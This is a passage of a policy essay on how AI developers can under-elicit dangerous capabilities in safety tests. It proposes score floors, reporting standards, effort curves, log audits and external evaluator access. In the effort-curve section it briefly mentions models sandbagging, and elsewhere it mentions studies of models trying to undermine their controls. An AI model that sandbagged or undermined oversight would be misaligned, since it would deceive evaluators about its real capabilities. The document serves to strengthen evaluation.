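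In 2017, the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer, includes higher speeds and leaves fewer test conditions unspecified. Using German data, the council estimated the gap at about 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022. The tighter rules helped a great deal, but the new test also needed monitoring.

An AI protocol could go wrong in the same way if it fixed the tasks but let developers choose the scaffold and the number of attempts. The gap would be harder to discover, because nobody has records of what attackers get out of a model comparable to the drivers' fuel records that exposed the gap between the car test and real driving. By the time such records existed, the harm would have happened. The closest substitute is a second team that tries to beat the official score. A threshold evaluation also has to represent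 unusually determined users, rather than the ordinary ones a car test represents.

### The floor under banks' risk models

Banks must hold capital in proportion to how risky their assets are. They can calculate this risk with a standard method, which gives each type of loan a fixed weight, or with their own models if their supervisor approves. A bank's own model often produces a lower figure and so a lower capital requirement. In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, compared how 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. The differences could move some banks' capital ratios by up to 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark.

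The committee responded in 2017 with an *output floor*, part of the Basel III rules. If R is the bank's risk-weighted assets, then

R = max(R_model, 0.725 × R_standard)

Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's own model gives €60 billion. The bank has to use €72.5 billion, so with a basic capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4.8 billion.

An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to run a standard protocol alongside its own test and report the higher score:

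S = max(S_own, S_standard)

The standard protocol's score does not need to be lowered, because a genuine success under either setup shows that the model can do the task. In the invented example, a developer whose own test gave 47.5% would have to use the standard protocol's 67%.

The comparison with banking also has limits. The standard banking method is arithmetic on a list of assets, but an unskilled team can run a standard AI test badly and get a low score. Banks can check their models against the loans that default every year, while AI catastrophes are too rare for developers to check their tests this way. A bank invests in its own model because the model can lower its capital requirement, but a developer's extra elicitation can only raise S, so a developer that wanted to avoid obligations would run the standard protocol and stop.

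### Matching the settings behind advertised scores

Developers have a strong incentive to get the best performance from a model when they advertise it. A regulator could use this incentive by requiring safety tests to use settings at least as strong as those behind any score the developer advertises for the same model. The requirement would become stricter whenever the developer advertised a score obtained with a better scaffold, and the regulator wouldn't have to rewrite the rule.

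This could matter a lot for some models. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness added 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI advertised the higher score, its hacking tests of Astra would also have to preserve the model's reasoning between steps and use compaction.

The rule would do less about refusals and repeated attempts, because advertised scores usually come from the public version of a model and often from a single attempt. Suppose the developer in the invented example advertised coding results from its better scaffold. It would have to use that scaffold in the safety test, but with one attempt per task, the model would score 47.5% even with refusals removed, which is below the trigger.

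Whether a scaffold is "at least as strong" can also be hard to judge, because one that works well for writing software may work poorly for planning a laboratory experiment. The developer could compare two scaffolds on harmless tasks from the relevant field and use the better one. The developer might also try to avoid the rule by advertising modest scores and letting other companies publish the impressive ones, so the rule should cover the scaffolds that the developer sells or recommends to customers. A model that stays inside the company may have no advertised scores. The rule therefore works best as an easy addition to a minimum requirement.

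### What a government tester would need

A government test takes the choice of settings away from the developer, but its quality depends on the people who run it. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the U.S. center, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The policy group IFP puts CAISI's operational budget at $15 million. At METR's suggested limit of $2 million per evaluation, these sums would pay for five to seven evaluations a year if CAISI did nothing else, while the British budget would pay for about 40.

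The testers would also need the kind of model access, engineering support and time that the European code requires. The executive order's 30 days is about as long as METR's suggested month, but it leaves little time to try again if the first setup fails. The American AI Security Act would allow an extension, but MeriTalk notes that it would also permit release if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by being too slow.

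Security limits who can do this testing. A helpful-only copy is more dangerous than the public product, and each organization that holds one is another target for thieves. Testing on the developer's own servers avoids extra copies, but the developer may be able to see the secret tasks. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

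The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests a compromise in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models and government agencies would make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on developers' money. The federation also objects to the NSA both setting the cyber standard and deciding which models meet it, because no outside experts could catch its mistakes. Under-elicitation is one mistake that secrecy would make hard to notice.

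Political pressure could be another problem. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the centre could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

A small agency could get more from its budget by retesting some models than by trying to test them all. If developers released 20 covered models a year and CAISSI retested five at random, each model would have a one-in-four chance of a second test. If large, avoidable elicitation gaps carried a penalty, the chance of a retest would give developers a reason to test properly the first time.

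## What should developers report, and can outsiders check it?

If a government agency retested one new model in four, outsiders would still have to judge the others from the developers' reports, so those reports would need to include much more than a score.

### What a reader needs to judge a low score

| What the developer should report | What a reader could find out from it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the tested model is the one customers get, or an earlier and weaker one |
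| Refusals and active safeguards | How many of the failures were refusals |
| Prompts | Whether the instructions were clear and left room for reasoning |
| Tools | Whether the model lacked something an attacker would have |
| Scaffold | Whether the software discarded information the model needed |
| Token budget, and how many runs reached it | Whether runs ended before the model had finished |
| Attempts and successes on each task | What the score would be under pass@1, pass@k or pass^k |
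| Scoring rule | How partial progress, cheating and broken tasks affected the score |
| Staff time and skills | Whether the testers worked as hard as a likely attacker would |
| Setups tried and dropped | Whether a higher-scoring setup is missing from the results |
| Reason for stopping | Whether the testers had reached a plateau, a deadline or a convenient result |

Developers can report some of these items as a single number, such as the share of failed runs that ended at the token limit. If that share were 40%, a larger token budget might well have changed the result. The last two items are hard to reconstruct later, so testers have to keep notes as they work.

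### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not trials with human participants. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, comparison scores such as those of human experts, and interpretation. A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all or most of the rest. Three criteria concern elicitation:

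| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was the released one, and which had safeguards | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs from the released model's |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, for instance in hours, or why they didn't try, and how far refusals affected the result |
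| Elicitation methods | Prompts, sampling methods such as best-of-N, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning | Much more detail, including the fine-tuning data, the way testers designed the prompts, and the limits on tokens or time |

Developers have good reason to test a model both with and without safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because removing refusals had weakened the model.

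STREAM covers most of the list above. Its checklist also includes results under other major test conditions, or a statement that the developer didn't try any. But it doesn't include the testers' reason for stopping. One of its model answers gives the staff time spent on elicitation, but full credit doesn't require it.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for describing a bad test exactly.

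### How existing reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. The standard came out after those reports, so the companies could not have written them to meet it.

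Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and for 8 of those 16, at least one report earned full credit. Results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 on a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

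No company met the other seven criteria on any test. None fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or named a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion.

A single testing choice can hide progress between models, as in one case that Reed and colleagues examined. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question has one right answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling, so a reader of OpenAI's results would have seen no progress. OpenAI had at least stated the answer format, so others could work out the problem afterwards.

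Reed and colleagues also added the human scores missing from DeepMind's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

The study covers three reports, all from companies that were already among the most open. Its authors thought reporting was becoming more detailed, and some of the 2026 system cards described earlier give specific settings.

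### A curve of score against effort

A developer that tests several setups can publish a score for each. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that scores 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with more scaffolding. It scores 63.7% when testers also raise the token and time limits and take the best of five answers. If the trigger score were 60%, a reader who saw only the first result would not know that the model could cross it. But because the last setup changes both the limits and the number of answers, the reader can't tell which change helped.

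With enough points, these scores form a curve that shows whether further work was still paying off. Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 hacking tasks, and its safety obligations begin at 50%:

| Staff-days of elicitation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 36% | 26% |
| 8 | 37% | 32% |
| 16 | 38% | 38% |

Both models end at 38%. If S is the latest score, T the trigger score, and b the number of points gained from each doubling of effort, then reaching the trigger would take

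2^((T − S) / b)

times as much effort as the testers have already spent. Model B is gaining 6 points per doubling, so it would need 4 times as much, or 64 staff-days. A small criminal group could manage that. Model A is gaining 1 point per doubling and would need 4,096 times as much, or about 65,000 staff-days.

The same score therefore supports a claim of inability for Model A but not for Model B. Model A's result is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% Wilson interval for 38 successes in 100 tasks only reaches about 48%. With only 40 tasks, the interval would probably have included 50%.

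A flat curve can still mislead. It could be flat because the tester worked for sixteen days without thinking to give the model a debugger, or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

The way a test counts success can also flatten the curve. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completed attacks that stopped at 20 million would have stayed at zero. A curve based on partial credit could have kept rising. A test that is too easy or contains broken tasks can also cap the score, however much the testers improve the setup.

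Developers should therefore say what they changed at each point, and preferably publish separate curves for tokens, attempts and staff time. The first two take little extra work, because testers can calculate the scores at smaller budgets from runs they have already done. For the staff-time curve, testers must save a score at each stage of their work.

### Stating assumptions and fixing settings in advance

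Any claim that a model is below a threshold depends on assumptions, and developers often leave them unstated. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish a list of these assumptions and defend each one. Outside experts would then review the defence. Development would have to stop if they found it inadequate or if the tests showed an unacceptable danger.

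For tests of an existing model, "Declare and Justify" names three assumptions: the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also be unable to cause the real harm, and the testers have adequately elicited the model's capabilities. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as a large enough gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability for testers to notice the signs in time. Weak elicitation shortens that warning because the signs appear later in the test results.

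Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend the elicitation assumption for misuse, since testers can have much deeper access to the model than the public. For harm that a model might cause on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart find it unclear how anyone could show that testers had done so.

A regulator that applied the proposal literally might have to stop most work on advanced models because, according to the paper, developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions would be useful even without the automatic halt. For example, a developer might state that nobody outside the company will raise the model's hacking score by more than 10 points within six months. It could defend that figure with an effort curve, and an outsider could disprove it by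 building a scaffold that raised the score by more than that.

Developers can also commit to parts of a test before they run it. STREAM gives full credit only if the developer says whether it chose its trigger scores before or after testing. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish in advance an illustrative list of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected. They accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and they don't think the list has to be binding.

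Testers learn how to improve a setup by watching it fail, so fixing everything in advance would defeat the purpose of elicitation. A sensible plan would fix the trigger score, the scoring rule, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals, a minimum token budget and the rule for stopping, but let testers keep improving prompts and scaffolds on the development tasks. If they later changed a fixed item, they would report the score before and after the change. Giving a dated copy of the plan to an outside organization would stop the company from rewriting it later.

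### Logs, reruns and access

A company can also misreport its tests. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Outsiders can check a developer's account of its testing against a random sample of its test logs, without reading all of them. If 5% of the failed runs failed for trivial reasons, such as a badly formatted command, a random sample of 5 failed runs has a 23% chance of including at least one of these trivial failures, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The European code's minimum of five samples per evaluation would therefore often miss a problem of this size. Outsiders need to draw the sample themselves from a complete log, because otherwise the developer could leave out runs that reflect badly on it.

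Logs can't show what a better setup would have achieved, so outsiders also need to run their own tests. Repeating the developer's test exactly would show whether the developer reported the score honestly. Outsiders would have to try to beat that score with their own scaffold to find an elicitation gap like the one on RE-Bench. Both tests require access to the same version of the model, even after the developer has replaced it.

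Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, the model's written reasoning, and a helpful-only version | Statements about the results and elicitation methods | At least 20 business days |
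| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over sampling, and the probabilities of possible outputs | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internal workings | Complete reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The first level can involve very little information. When METR tested one of OpenAI's models, for example, OpenAI simply attested that its own results did not contradict METR's findings. Outside testers have also had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

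Charnock and colleagues believe companies could already offer AL2. However, outsiders need the transcripts to check elicitation, and those come only with AL3. The authors note that a company can choose different levels for different kinds of access. It could therefore share transcripts without giving access to the model's internal workings, which is the bigger security risk.

AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. It also recommends that developers share relevant internal test results with the evaluators.

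Outside reviewers can help readers by saying which of their conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR had a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. It noted that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of AI research ability.

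### What became of the September pledges

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo now does embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

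Anthropic went further than OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly, but it cannot veto the team's findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team is kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

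These terms should let METR find out why Anthropic's testers stopped when they did, if it chooses to look. METR's website shows that it has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it was already reviewing such reports before the team moved in.

METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The specialist reviewer therefore has the weakest right to publish on the subject where a company may have the least commercial reason to publicize a high score. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding that right after the review.

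OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that their access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and that OpenAI selects the employees they can interview. OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence from publication, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, and that Apollo can disclose when OpenAI declines to attest.

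None of the four assessments is mainly about elicitation. METR can choose how to look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, so it could find some. Transluce may come closest. It is examining whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough, and in 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, both had earlier sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

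### Hazards, secrets and cost

Publishing some details of elicitation would help attackers, since a full description of how testers got round a model's refusals also shows others how to do it. STREAM lets a developer leave such details out if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes that party's statement about them. The statement's value depends on the party's access, because a reviewer can confirm that the elicitation was sound after reading the transcripts but not from a summary alone.

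Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because companies have a commercial reason to define them broadly. Some of the concern is justified, since evaluators who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and many evaluators also work for competitors. But a test's token limit or number of attempts reveals much less, so secrecy seems a poor reason to leave them out of a report.

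Most of the reporting takes little work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Outside access is more burdensome because a company needs staff to supervise the evaluators and protect its systems, and a 20-business-day test can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to manage the evaluators' requests and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

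Even complete and honest disclosure doesn't make a developer test more thoroughly. A company could accurately report that it used a basic scaffold, allowed one attempt per task and stopped after two days because the release was due, and the model's score would still be below the level that triggers safeguards. Readers would know not to trust the score, but the safeguards would take effect only if the company changed its mind or someone had the power to reject the test.
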